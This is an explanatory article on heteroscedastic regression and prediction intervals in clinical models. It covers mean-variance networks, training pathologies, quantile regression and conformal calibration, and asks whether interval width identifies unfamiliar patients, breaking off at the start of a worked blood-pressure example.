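# Heteroscedastic regression in clinical models and whether interval width flags unfamiliar patients

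## What a patient-specific interval says, and what flagging an unfamiliar patient would require

In heteroscedastic regression, the spread of the outcome around its predicted mean can vary with the input. In clinical use, the input is a patient's record, scan or recording, and the outcome is a number, such as the concentration of a drug in the blood, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, or the length of an operation. An ordinary regression model returns one predicted number per patient, while a heteroscedastic model returns a mean and a variance, which together give an interval whose width is specific to that patient.

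Nobody designed the variance that sets the interval's width to flag unfamiliar patients, and whether it does so anyway is largely an empirical question. If the width grew whenever a patient differed from the patients in the training data, a hospital could use it as a warning system with almost no extra work.

### The Gaussian model and its interval

The standard version assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution around the mean:

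y | x ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x))

Here x is everything the model receives about a patient, y is the outcome, μ(x) is the predicted mean and σ²(x) is the predicted variance. A neural network that outputs both μ(x) and σ²(x) is called a mean-variance network. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) gives the resulting interval as μ(x) − zσ(x) to μ(x) + zσ(x), where 1 − α is the stated probability that the interval contains y and z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. For a 90% interval, z is 1.645.

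In an invented example, a model predicts a patient's systolic blood pressure tomorrow with a mean of 120 mmHg and σ = 10. The 90% interval is 120 ± 16.45, or about 103.6 to 136.4, and its width is 32.9. If the model is right, nine in ten patients with the same record will have a pressure in that range tomorrow. For another patient with the same predicted mean but σ = 20, the interval runs from about 87 to 153.

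Constant-variance (homoscedastic) regression fits a single σ to all patients. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes noise that is constant across the input space from noise that varies with the input. With a constant σ of 10, a healthy thirty-year-old and a patient in septic shock would both get an interval 32.9 mmHg wide, so the width could not distinguish one patient from another. A heteroscedastic model at least allows the two widths to differ.

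### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The interval above is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the patient's actual outcome with a stated probability. Coskun (2024), in *Prediction interval*, describes its use in monitoring, where earlier measurements are used to calculate a range that should contain the next one with a probability of, say, 95%.

Clinical papers also report confidence intervals, which express uncertainty about an estimate, not an outcome. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, a web calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it returns a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval describes how much the estimated risk might have differed if the developers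 had drawn a different sample of patients. It can't be a range of outcomes, because the patient will either die or be severely disabled at six months, or not.

For a continuous outcome, a model can give both a confidence interval for the mean and a prediction interval for an individual, and the prediction interval can be far wider. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, use a constant-variance linear regression to predict forced expiratory volume, a measure of lung function in litres, from age, height and sex. Their data cover 654 children and adolescents aged 3 to 19. The estimated mean has variance V, which comes from uncertainty in the regression coefficients, and individual outcomes vary around the true mean with residual variance σ². The 95% confidence interval is approximately the estimate ± 1.96√V, and the 95% prediction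 interval is approximately the estimate ± 1.96√(V + σ²).

| Patients in the development data | Width of 95% confidence interval, mean (range) | Width of 95% prediction interval, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 237 | 0.206 L (0.148–0.513) | 1.642 L (1.635–1.708) |
| 654 | 0.124 L (0.089–0.309) | 1.634 L (1.631–1.658) |

In linear regression, V grows as a patient's predictor values move away from the bulk of the data, so the confidence interval widens for unfamiliar patients. With data on 654 children, the widest confidence interval was about three and a half times the narrowest. The widest prediction interval was only 1.7% wider than the narrowest, a difference probably too small for a clinician to notice. The prediction interval varies so little because its width depends on the sum of σ² and V. The residual variance σ² was 0.173, while V works out at only about 0.006 even for the least typical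 child. Whittle and colleagues calculate that even with a hundred million patients, the mean prediction interval would shrink only to 1.629 L.

Published papers do not always label these intervals clearly. *Multiscale spatial relationship‐based model for predicting bladder wall dose in pelvic radiotherapy* reports one interval for the mean predicted dose and another for the individual predicted dose, and calls both "95% confidence intervals". Readers can tell the two types apart only by the formula. An interval without a σ² term describes the uncertainty in the estimated mean.

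The interval of a single mean-variance network has the opposite gap. Its formula, μ ± 1.645σ(x), contains no V at all.

### Noise variance and model uncertainty

The two terms in Whittle's formula correspond to noise variance and model uncertainty, which are distinguished throughout the literature. Noise variance, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in the outcome that remains among patients with the same recorded inputs, however many of them one observes. Blood pressure that varies from hour to hour produces this kind of uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the prediction function, which more relevant data would reduce. If a model was trained on only three pregnant patients, model uncertainty is high for a fourth.

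Noise variance depends on which features the hospital records. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features and adding them to x can reduce it. If half of the spread in our invented patient's pressure comes from a drug that the record omits, adding the drug to the record lowers σ, even though the patient has not changed.

The predicted variance σ²(x) represents noise variance rather than model uncertainty. Networks that predict it are usually trained by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which penalises outcomes that the predicted distribution made improbable. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) explains that this loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted mean and variance equal the true mean and the true noise variance. Practitioners commonly estimate model uncertainty separately, such as by training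 several networks and measuring how much their predicted means differ. The result also does not apply to inputs that never occur in the data, because the loss is computed only on patients in the data.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks on one dataset to estimate depth from a single photograph, then applied them to indoor scenes from an unrelated dataset. The average noise variance fell from 0.485 on the original test images to 0.461 on the unfamiliar ones, while model uncertainty, which they estimated by running the network many times with random parts switched off, rose from 2.78 to 4.87. In networks trained on a quarter of the data, noise variance fell from 0.506 to 0.388 between the same two sets of images, and model uncertainty rose from 7.73 to 15.0.

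This result comes from one vision task, averaged over pixels, and may not carry over to clinical data. Kendall and Gal also found that, on ordinary test images, the two measures ranked pixels very similarly when the network had only one of them available. They suggested that each measure compensates for the absence of the other. The fitted σ²(x) may therefore carry some information about unfamiliarity, even though its target does not.

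Researchers agree less on the vocabulary than on the formulas. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two words can distinguish, and that different groups use them differently. The term "model uncertainty" also varies in meaning. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, use it only for the effect of modelling choices, such as picking a random forest over a logistic regression. They treat sampling error and differences between hospitals as separate parts of epistemic uncertainty. Here the term is broader and covers every kind of doubt about the prediction function.

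### Four kinds of unfamiliar patient

"Unfamiliar" covers at least four situations, and a width that responds to one of them may not respond to another.

The easiest unfamiliar patient to detect is one with a value outside the training range. The lung-function data stop at age 19, so a developer could flag a 45-year-old by comparing each predictor with its recorded minimum and maximum, without using the predicted variance. Images and electrocardiogram traces are harder, since a scan from a new machine may have ordinary pixel values and still look unlike anything in the training set. For such inputs, researchers use feature-space density, a measure of how close an input lies to the training data in a network's internal representation.

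A sparsely represented patient belongs to a kind that occurs rarely in the training data. Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are more uncertain for people with less common combinations of predictor values. Each value may be common by itself. For example, many patients are under 30 and many take warfarin, but few patients under 30 take warfarin. The line between rare and absent is blurry, since one transplanted heart among ten thousand echocardiograms is not very different from none. For that reason, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) suggest treating both conditions as model uncertainty in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on signals such as the electrocardiogram. The distinction still matters for testing, because only patients who are in the training data, however rare, can affect the fitted variance.

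A patient can also be unfamiliar because their outcome lies outside the training range. Gustafsson and colleagues created this situation with heart ultrasound by training models to predict the volume of the left ventricle from images taken at the end of contraction, when the chamber is small, and testing them on images taken just before contraction, when it is large. A clinical equivalent would be using a model trained on outpatients for a patient with a grossly dilated heart. An unfamiliar outcome often comes with an unfamiliar input, as it does here, because the enlarged chamber is visible in the image. However, a drug concentration can be far above anything in the training data even when the patient's age, weight and kidney function are all unremarkable.

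Hidden shift is a change in how outcomes arise that does not show in the model's inputs, x. Suppose a second hospital measures blood pressure after five minutes of rest, the first did not, and both store the result in the same field. If the model predicts tomorrow's pressure and x omits the resting protocol, two patients with identical records in the two hospitals get identical μ(x) and σ(x), and therefore identical intervals. Better training or a non-Gaussian model would not fix this, because no score computed from x alone can separate two patients who have the same x.

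Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk and applied them all to the same 100 patients from Leuven. When only the random sample of training patients varied, the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When they also varied the modelling method, the definitions and handling of the predictors, and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), the range averaged 0.39 even with 10,000 training patients. Modelling choices account for part of that spread, and the large training sets were synthetic, so 0.39 is not an estimate of hidden shift alone. Still, the results show why an interval computed within a single study can be narrow for reasons that have little to do with how well the model would work at another hospital.

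Hidden shift is also a problem for defining model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there can be uncertainty that is not noise and that no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces, but that a single observation obtained by a different mechanism eliminates. For example, if a laboratory analyser has a constant offset of unknown sign, ten thousand more readings from the same machine will not reveal the offset, but one reference sample will.

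### Two jobs for the width

The width of a prediction interval serves two purposes. The first is calibrated coverage. Coverage is the share of patients whose actual outcome falls inside their interval, and calibration is agreement between stated and observed coverage, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. The second is ranking. When patients are sorted from widest to narrowest interval, those near the top should have the largest likely errors or, in a different use, be the least like the training data.

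A model can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. Prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 for the familiar patients and 20 for the unfamiliar ones. Model A gives every patient an interval of the same width. Model B correctly makes the intervals twice as wide for unfamiliar patients, but it predicts standard deviations of 5 and 10, half the true values.

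| | Half-width, familiar | Half-width, unfamiliar | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, unfamiliar | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.1 | 18.1 | 93% | 63% | 90% |
| Model B | 8.2 | 16.4 | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Model A passes a test of overall coverage, but its intervals miss more than a third of the outcomes among unfamiliar patients. Its intervals are all equally wide, so their width can't be used to flag those patients. Model B is badly overconfident, but its interval widths separate unfamiliar patients from familiar ones perfectly. Model B is easier to repair, because doubling every standard deviation restores 90% coverage in both groups without changing the order of the patients. Rescaling Model A's intervals would still leave them equally wide.

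Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that a constant standard deviation can match a population's average error without providing any information specific to an individual. Intervals that vary in width can be equally uninformative. In their analytic example, the outcome is a standard normal variable and the scale of the predicted distribution is drawn at random, independently of the outcome, yet every predicted percentile holds exactly on average. Good overall coverage is therefore no evidence that a model gives wide intervals to the right patients.

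Ranking patients by likely error also differs from ranking them by unfamiliarity. Patients with atrial fibrillation have blood pressures that vary from beat to beat, and a training set may include thousands of them. Suppose their noise standard deviation is 20 mmHg, while an unfamiliar patient has a noise standard deviation of 10 and model uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10. Variances add, so the unfamiliar patient's total standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1. Even if the interval includes model uncertainty in full, it is 46.5 mmHg wide for the unfamiliar patient and 65.8 for a familiar patient with fibrillation. These widths rank the patients correctly by likely error, but they fail to single out the unfamiliar patient, because any threshold low enough to flag that patient also flags the patients with fibrillation.

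### What a clinician would do with the flag

Which ranking of patients matters depends on how the uncertainty score will be used. A hospital may want selective prediction, in which the software reports a prediction only when the score is below a threshold and a clinician handles the remaining patients. The natural score for this is likely error, whatever its source. A clinician may instead want to know when to order a test. De Jong and colleagues cite a proposal to run a heart perfusion scan only for patients whose electrocardiogram a classifier labels with high uncertainty. The score may also be used to decide when to ignore the model. Riley and colleagues write that when an estimate is very uncertain, doctor and patient may be justified in deciding together not to use it and to look for more reliable information alongside expert opinion.

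In theory, noise and model uncertainty call for different responses. If the problem is noise in the electrocardiogram, a second reader of the same trace can do no better than the best possible model, so the sensible step is a new recording or a different test. If the model was trained on too few similar patients, an experienced cardiologist may well read the trace correctly. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet act on this distinction in classification, where estimates of the two uncertainties correlate strongly and current methods cannot reliably separate them. They add that a clinician may outperform the model even when it estimates high noise, because that estimate also comes from an imperfect model.

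A model can flag unfamiliar patients without using the variance. Barreñada and colleagues mention a cruder rule: abstain unless a prediction rests on an effective sample of at least ten patients. They concede that this rule leaves out some sources of uncertainty, and a change in measurement at the next hospital would be one of them.

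## How a model learns a mean and a variance together

The mean-variance network dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output to an ordinary regression network to predict the variance. An exponential function kept this output positive. Hospitals record each patient's outcome, which serves as the target for the mean, but nobody records a variance for an individual patient. Nix and Weigend therefore used a loss function that uses the errors of the predicted mean in place of the missing target.

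### The loss and its gradients

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) comes from the formula for the normal distribution. Taking the negative logarithm of the density and dropping a constant leaves, for one patient,

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a large variance. The second penalises an error in the mean, but less when the variance is large. Suppose a blood pressure prediction misses by 10 mmHg. The loss is 3.61 if the predicted standard deviation σ was 5, 2.80 if it was 10 and 3.12 if it was 20, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error.

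Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The direction of each step depends on two gradients:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

With the mean held fixed, the second gradient is zero when σ² equals the squared error. For a group of patients with the same record x, it averages to zero when

σ²(x) = average of (y − μ(x))² over those patients.

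Few patients have identical records, but the network is a continuous function of the record x, so the fitted variance approximates the average squared error over patients with similar records. Nix and Weigend point out that fitting the variance this way amounts to training a second network to predict the squared errors.

A test of the method on simulated data with a known noise variance used 1,000 points for training and 100,000 for evaluation. About 67.0% of new outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation of the mean and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.548 with the absolute error, only slightly below the 0.584 for the true standard deviation. A wide interval means that a large error is more likely, but many patients with wide intervals will still have small errors by chance.

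### The variance includes misfit of the mean

The squared errors contain more than noise. If m(x) is the true mean for patients with record x, then

average of (y − μ(x))² = noise variance + (m(x) − μ(x))²

In an invented example, one group of patients has a noise standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the model's mean is 15 mmHg too low for all of them. The best-fitting variance is 100 + 225 = 325, which gives a standard deviation of 18.0 mmHg and a 90% interval 59.3 mmHg wide. With a correct mean, the interval would be 32.9 mmHg wide.

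Nix and Weigend demonstrated this on recordings of a laser's intensity, where the known source of noise was rounding to whole numbers, which could shift a value by at most 0.5. But the predicted standard deviations ran from about 0.5 to 6.9, so most of that range must come from the model fitting the data poorly. The predicted standard deviations were larger near the edge of the region the data covered.

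A mean-variance network can therefore widen its intervals for sparsely represented patients, even though it isn't trained to estimate model uncertainty. The fitted variance rises if the mean fits these patients badly and the training data contain enough of them to show large errors. This can't happen for a kind of patient who never appears in the data. The effect also weakened on new data in the laser example. The share of outcomes within two predicted standard deviations fell from 94.9% on the training points to 88.0% on later ones, and the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error fell from 0.557 to 0.366.

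With repeated measurements, a developer can partly separate noise from misfit. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, trained one network on clean images and another on the same images with artificial noise, then subtracted the first network's predicted variance from the second's. The difference recovered the noise pattern they had added. They applied the same idea to repeated gene-silencing experiments, using averages of the repeats as the cleaner data. Averaging two or three blood pressure readings would remove only part of the noise, so the separation would be rougher in clinical use.

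### When the mean overfits

The variance can also be far too small. Many modern networks have enough weights to reproduce every training outcome exactly, including the noise. When a network does this, the residual y − μ is zero and the gradient with respect to the variance becomes 1/(2σ²), which is always positive. Each training step therefore lowers σ², and the gradient grows as σ² shrinks.

If the model fits a training patient exactly, the loss has no minimum, because that patient contributes log σ, which keeps falling as σ shrinks. It is 0 at σ = 1, −2.3 at σ = 0.1 and −4.6 at σ = 0.01. If the model predicts σ = 0.1 for a new patient and misses by 10, that patient's loss is almost 5,000.

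Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured the damage on QM9, a dataset of small molecules with computed chemical properties. For one electron energy, a network trained with the ordinary NLL had an average loss of 281 on test molecules. Multiplying all its predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out molecules, reduced the loss to −1.94. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the same rescaling reduced the loss from 27.4 to 3.37. It made much less difference on two datasets of tabular records, where training had stopped before the network could memorise the outcomes.

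Rescaling does not change the order of the variances, as with Model B in the earlier example. Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often still ranked test molecules correctly by error.

### Unequal weight on the errors

Another problem is that the gradient on the mean, (μ − y)/σ², shrinks as the predicted variance grows. Suppose the model makes the same error of 10 on two patients but predicts standard deviations of 5 and 20. The gradients are 10/25 = 0.4 and 10/400 = 0.025, so the first patient's error has sixteen times as much influence on the mean.

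This weighting is sensible when σ reflects real noise, because a noisy outcome provides less information about the mean. Early in training, however, σ may be large only because the network has not yet learned to predict that patient's outcome. The low weight then slows the learning that would have reduced the error, a problem Nix and Weigend warned about in 1994.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* shows how severe the effect can be, using a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). A network trained on the squared error alone fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the NLL still fitted part of it badly after ten million. It had fitted one region first, the variance there had shrunk, and points in that region then dominated the gradient. This reduced the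 effective chance of drawing a training point from the badly fitted region from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The paper's remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each patient's loss by σ^(2β). The training algorithm treats this factor as a constant, so it changes the size of each step without creating an incentive to alter σ. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

| β | Gradient, σ = 5 | Gradient, σ = 20 | Ratio |
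|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 0.4 | 0.025 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With β = 1, the mean's gradient is the same as under squared error. The variance's gradient is still zero when σ² equals the average squared error, so σ² still estimates that error.

On a task of predicting how an object moves when pushed, β = 0.5 cut the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The ordinary NLL had neglected the most important points, those where the object was in contact with something. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On twelve standard tabular datasets, the ordinary NLL was statistically level with the most accurate method on five, β = 0.5 on seven, and plain squared error on all twelve. For estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 reduced the error only from 0.3854 to 0.3789, and the log-likelihood got worse. The paper evaluates β-NLL on accuracy and likelihood,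 neither of which measures whether the variance rises for unfamiliar inputs.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see the weighting problem in their experiments. When they trained until the mean stopped improving, the ordinary NLL gave means about as accurate as the other methods did. They suspect that researchers often stop training when the validation NLL is lowest, while the mean is still improving. Stopping early may explain some reported failures, but it can't explain the poor fit to the sine curve, which persisted after ten million updates.

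### Fitting the mean first

An obvious way round both problems is to delay the variance. Nix and Weigend already trained in three phases:

1. They split the data into halves A and B and fitted the mean on A by squared error, using B to decide when to stop.
2. They froze the mean and fitted the variance to the squared errors on B, using A to decide when to stop.
3. They split the data again at random and trained all the weights together on the full loss.

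Swapping the halves in the second phase helps prevent variance collapse. If the mean has memorised some outcomes in A, its errors on A are misleadingly small, but its errors on B resemble those on new patients.

In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019), Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg objected to the joint phase because a single observation can't determine both a mean and a variance. If the mean is known, though, the squared error provides an estimate of the variance. They therefore train the mean alone at first, then alternate between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed.

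Detlefsen and colleagues combined this with two changes that mattered more. The first was to train the network on clusters of neighbouring points instead of the usual small random batches of data. In a random batch, a patient with an unusual record will often be the only one of that kind, so there is no similar patient to help estimate the local variance. To keep crowded regions from counting too heavily, they divided each point's contribution by its probability of selection.

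The second change accounts for uncertainty about the variance. The network outputs a distribution over variances, and averaging over it turns the normal curve into a Student's t, which has heavier tails. At three degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 2.35 scale units on either side of the mean, compared with 1.645 for the normal. In principle, this suits patients whose variance is estimated from only a few observations, but the network must learn how many degrees of freedom to assign from those same observations.

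Detlefsen and colleagues checked the predicted variances against more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, using the spread across years as a reference value for each calendar day. Their combined method had the smallest error, closely followed by an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process, a model that computes its uncertainty from the distances between data points. A standard mean-variance network severely underestimated the variance. In separate tests of the components on four tabular datasets, the neighbourhood batches and the Student's t distribution improved the likelihood most. They used a separate mechanism to move the variance towards a preset value for inputs far from the data, because the alternating schedule does not do this.

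### Protecting the mean during joint training

Stirn and colleagues criticise sequential fitting because someone has to decide when the mean has converged, and stopping too soon makes the variance estimate worse. Entirely separate networks for the mean and variance also learn the same features twice. To read echocardiograms, for example, each network would need its own layers to find the heart's outline.

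Their alternative trains both outputs at once but prevents the variance from affecting the mean. It makes two changes to the gradients:

1. It multiplies the mean's gradient by σ², which cancels the division and leaves the plain error μ − y.
2. It blocks the variance's gradient from altering the layers that the two outputs share.

Every update to the mean is then identical to the one a mean-only network would make from the same starting point, so adding a variance output can't make the mean less accurate. Stirn and colleagues call a model with this property "faithful". For the same reason, adding the variance output can't improve the mean either.

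The faithful network was best or tied for best in accuracy on all eleven tabular datasets and in calibration on eight. The network trained with the ordinary NLL was best or tied in accuracy on only one. On a dataset about ship engines, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its root mean squared error was 0.533, against 0.0247 for the faithful network. However, the faithful network's variance estimates were not always reliable. On a small housing dataset, its average log-likelihood was −17.4, while using a variance of 1 for every data point scored −0.965. A result that poor usually comes from a few points with large errors and tiny predicted variances.

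In another simulation, Stirn and colleagues placed 498 points in the middle of the input range and one isolated point on each side. The ordinary network missed one of the isolated points badly and compensated with a high variance. Setting β = 0.5 did not fully fix this. With β = 1 or the faithful method, the mean passed through both points.

The ordinary network's wide interval resulted from a training failure, but it did mark the isolated point as poorly predicted. This repair removes that warning. Once the mean passes through a lone observation, the residual there is zero and the data provide no reason for a wide interval, even though the model has seen only one such patient and the next may be very different. The width of a rare patient's interval can therefore depend on whether training neglected or memorised the few similar patients in the data.

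### Regularisation and Bayesian versions

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, treat neglect and memorisation as two extremes of the same problem. They study networks with far more weights than the data require and add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation:

ρ·L + (1 − ρ)·[γ·‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)·‖φ‖²]

Here L is the average NLL, and θ and φ are the weights of the mean and variance networks. The setting ρ determines how much the data count relative to the penalty, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks.

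When ρ is close to 1, the mean passes through the training outcomes and the variance collapses. With more of the penalty on the mean, the mean becomes nearly flat and the variance network fits all the errors as noise, sometimes matching each training patient's error individually. A wide interval then shows only that a similar training patient had an outcome far from the average. In a region between these extremes, both functions follow the data without memorising them.

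When regularisation is weak, the switch from one extreme to the other is abrupt, so a small change in settings can turn narrow intervals into wide ones. Penalising the mean alone does not prevent instability, because even a flat mean will exactly equal some patient's outcome, and the variance for that patient can then shrink towards zero. Wong-Toi and colleagues use their analysis to search over one setting instead of two, and report better calibration on tabular and climate data.

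Bayesian methods replace a hand-picked penalty with prior distributions. Some place a prior on the variance, which discourages extreme values. In the twelve-dataset comparison from *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, these methods generally achieved better likelihoods than β-NLL. Immer and colleagues proposed that the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), the "natural parameters" of the normal distribution, instead of μ and σ². Both pairs describe the same curve. Jordahn and colleagues tested a network trained with this version of the loss, but without a Bayesian treatment of its weights. It performed about as well as the ordinary NLL once they had rescaled the variances.

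### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues' method follows the 1994 procedure but stops after its second phase. They train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. Because the network was not trained on those outcomes, its errors on them do not shrink to zero.

A network trained to predict the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. Suppose atrial fibrillation makes blood pressure more variable but leaves its average unchanged. Heart rhythm doesn't help a network predict the average, so the network's last layer may not represent it. A variance fitted to that layer would then give patients with and without fibrillation the same interval. The faithful method carries the same risk, because it prevents the variance fit from changing the shared layers.

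Jordahn and colleagues therefore fit a simple linear variance model to each layer of the frozen network, including early ones, and average the predictions. For one molecular energy, this gave a test NLL of −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best network trained on the mean and variance together (lower is better). For another energy, the method beat the jointly trained networks with as few as 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the training set. On California house prices, however, β-NLL did better, scoring 0.434 compared with 0.519 for the new method.

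Further tests suggest that the last layer often retains the relevant information in a form that a linear model can't use. A small nonlinear network fitted to the last layer closed the gap on ten of thirteen prediction tasks, but only with carefully chosen regularisation.

### Ranking unfamiliar molecules

Jordahn and colleagues also tested whether predicted variance identifies unfamiliar inputs. They mixed test molecules from QM9 with about the same number from another dataset, Alchemy, and ranked them by variance. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule has a larger variance than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table summarises their results for networks that predict ten chemical properties.

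| Training method | Mean AUROC over ten properties | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 0.817 | 0.680 | 0.925 |
| Natural parameters | 0.837 | 0.686 | 0.973 |
| β-NLL | 0.819 | 0.679 | 0.922 |
| Faithful | 0.671 | 0.399 | 0.821 |
| Fitted afterwards, average of layers | 0.786 | 0.706 | 0.958 |
| Fitted afterwards, one model on all layers | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.952 |

The variance carried some information about unfamiliarity in nearly every case, but the amount differed between properties, even for the same molecules. The faithful method did worst. Its lowest score, 0.399, means unfamiliar molecules more often had the smaller variance, although the score varied a lot between training runs.

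For four of the energies, only the variances fitted afterwards and averaged over layers differed appreciably among familiar test molecules. The ordinary NLL gave these molecules nearly constant variances, which are useless for ranking them by error. Yet the NLL variances separated unfamiliar molecules from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93, compared with about 0.71 for the averaged method. AUROC depends only on the order of the variances, so small but consistent differences are enough for a high AUROC. A developer who picks the method with the best likelihood, or the best ranking of errors, may therefore get a worse detector of unfamiliar cases.

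Using molecules could also make the variance seem better at flagging unfamiliar inputs than it is. These networks compute the variance as a sum over atoms, so a dataset with larger molecules might receive larger variances because of size alone. A patient's record has no comparable sum. Jordahn and colleagues found no simple increase in variance with atom count among the QM9 molecules, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for Alchemy.

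### Quantile regression

All the methods so far assume a symmetric distribution around the mean, which fits some clinical outcomes poorly. If a model predicts a drug concentration with a mean of 10 mg/L and σ = 8 mg/L, the 90% Gaussian interval runs from −3.2 to 23.2 mg/L, even though a concentration can't be negative.

Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, the model learns the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for each record. It does so with the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile q at level τ is

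- τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

At τ = 0.95, an outcome 10 units above the prediction q gives a loss of 9.5, and one 10 units below gives a loss of 0.5. A small increase in q reduces the loss for every outcome above it, at a rate of τ, and increases the loss for every outcome below it, at a rate of 1 − τ. The two effects balance when the share of outcomes below q is τ, which is the definition of the quantile. The argument does not assume a normal distribution, and the two ends of the interval can lie at different distances from the centre.

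The method shares other weaknesses with the NLL. A network that memorises every training outcome can set both quantiles equal to that outcome, which reduces the pinball loss to zero and the interval to a point. Extreme quantiles also take many patients to estimate. Among ten patients of a rare kind, an average of only 0.5 have outcomes below the true 5th percentile, so the model must estimate that end of the interval mostly from other kinds of patient. Like the NLL, the pinball loss does not constrain the width for kinds of patient absent from the data.

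### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects the coverage of an existing model's intervals, whether Gaussian or quantile, by using patients whom the model has not seen. For a mean-variance network it works as follows:

1. Set aside n calibration patients and leave them out of training.
2. For each one, compute the score sᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ), which is the error measured in predicted standard deviations.
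3. Sort the scores and let q̂ be the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Give each new patient the interval μ(x) ± q̂·σ(x).

With 199 calibration patients and a target of 90%, k is 180. If the 180th smallest score is 2.1, the multiplier becomes 2.1 instead of the Gaussian 1.645, and a patient with σ = 10 gets an interval 42 units wide.

The guarantee is that a new patient's outcome falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 1 − α:

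P(y ∈ interval) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 90.5% in the example. The proof requires the calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the lowest k with a probability of at least k/(n + 1). The outcomes need not be normally distributed, and the model need not be accurate, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

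Conformalised quantile regression applies the same procedure to the predicted quantiles. The score is

sᵢ = max(q_low(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − q_high(xᵢ))

This score is positive when the outcome lies outside the interval and negative when it lies inside. The corrected interval runs from q_low(x) − q̂ to q_high(x) + q̂, so every patient's interval grows or shrinks by the same amount.

Jordahn and colleagues compared conformal and Gaussian intervals on thirteen prediction tasks. At a stated level of 90%, conformal intervals of constant width covered 89.9% of outcomes on average, and those scaled by a mean-variance network's σ(x) covered 89.7%. Gaussian intervals covered between 88.0% and 94.3%, depending on the network. The scaled conformal intervals had a mean width of 1.11 times the constant width and a median of 0.86 times, so the typical interval was narrower but a minority were much wider.

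Both forms of conformal calibration, like the rescaling of Model B, leave the same patients with the widest intervals, so they can't make width a better flag for unfamiliar patients.

The guarantee is also an average over the whole population. In a hospital where 5% of patients belong to a rare group, the intervals could miss every outcome in that group and still cover 90% of outcomes overall, if they covered 94.7% of the outcomes among everyone else. Patients from a different hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration patients, in which case the guarantee does not hold for them even on average.

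## A worked example of what happens to the variance where there are no patients

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict systolic blood pressure from age, using 1,000 patients spread evenly between ages 40 and 80. The fitted mean is 100 + 0.5 × age, and the noise grows with age:

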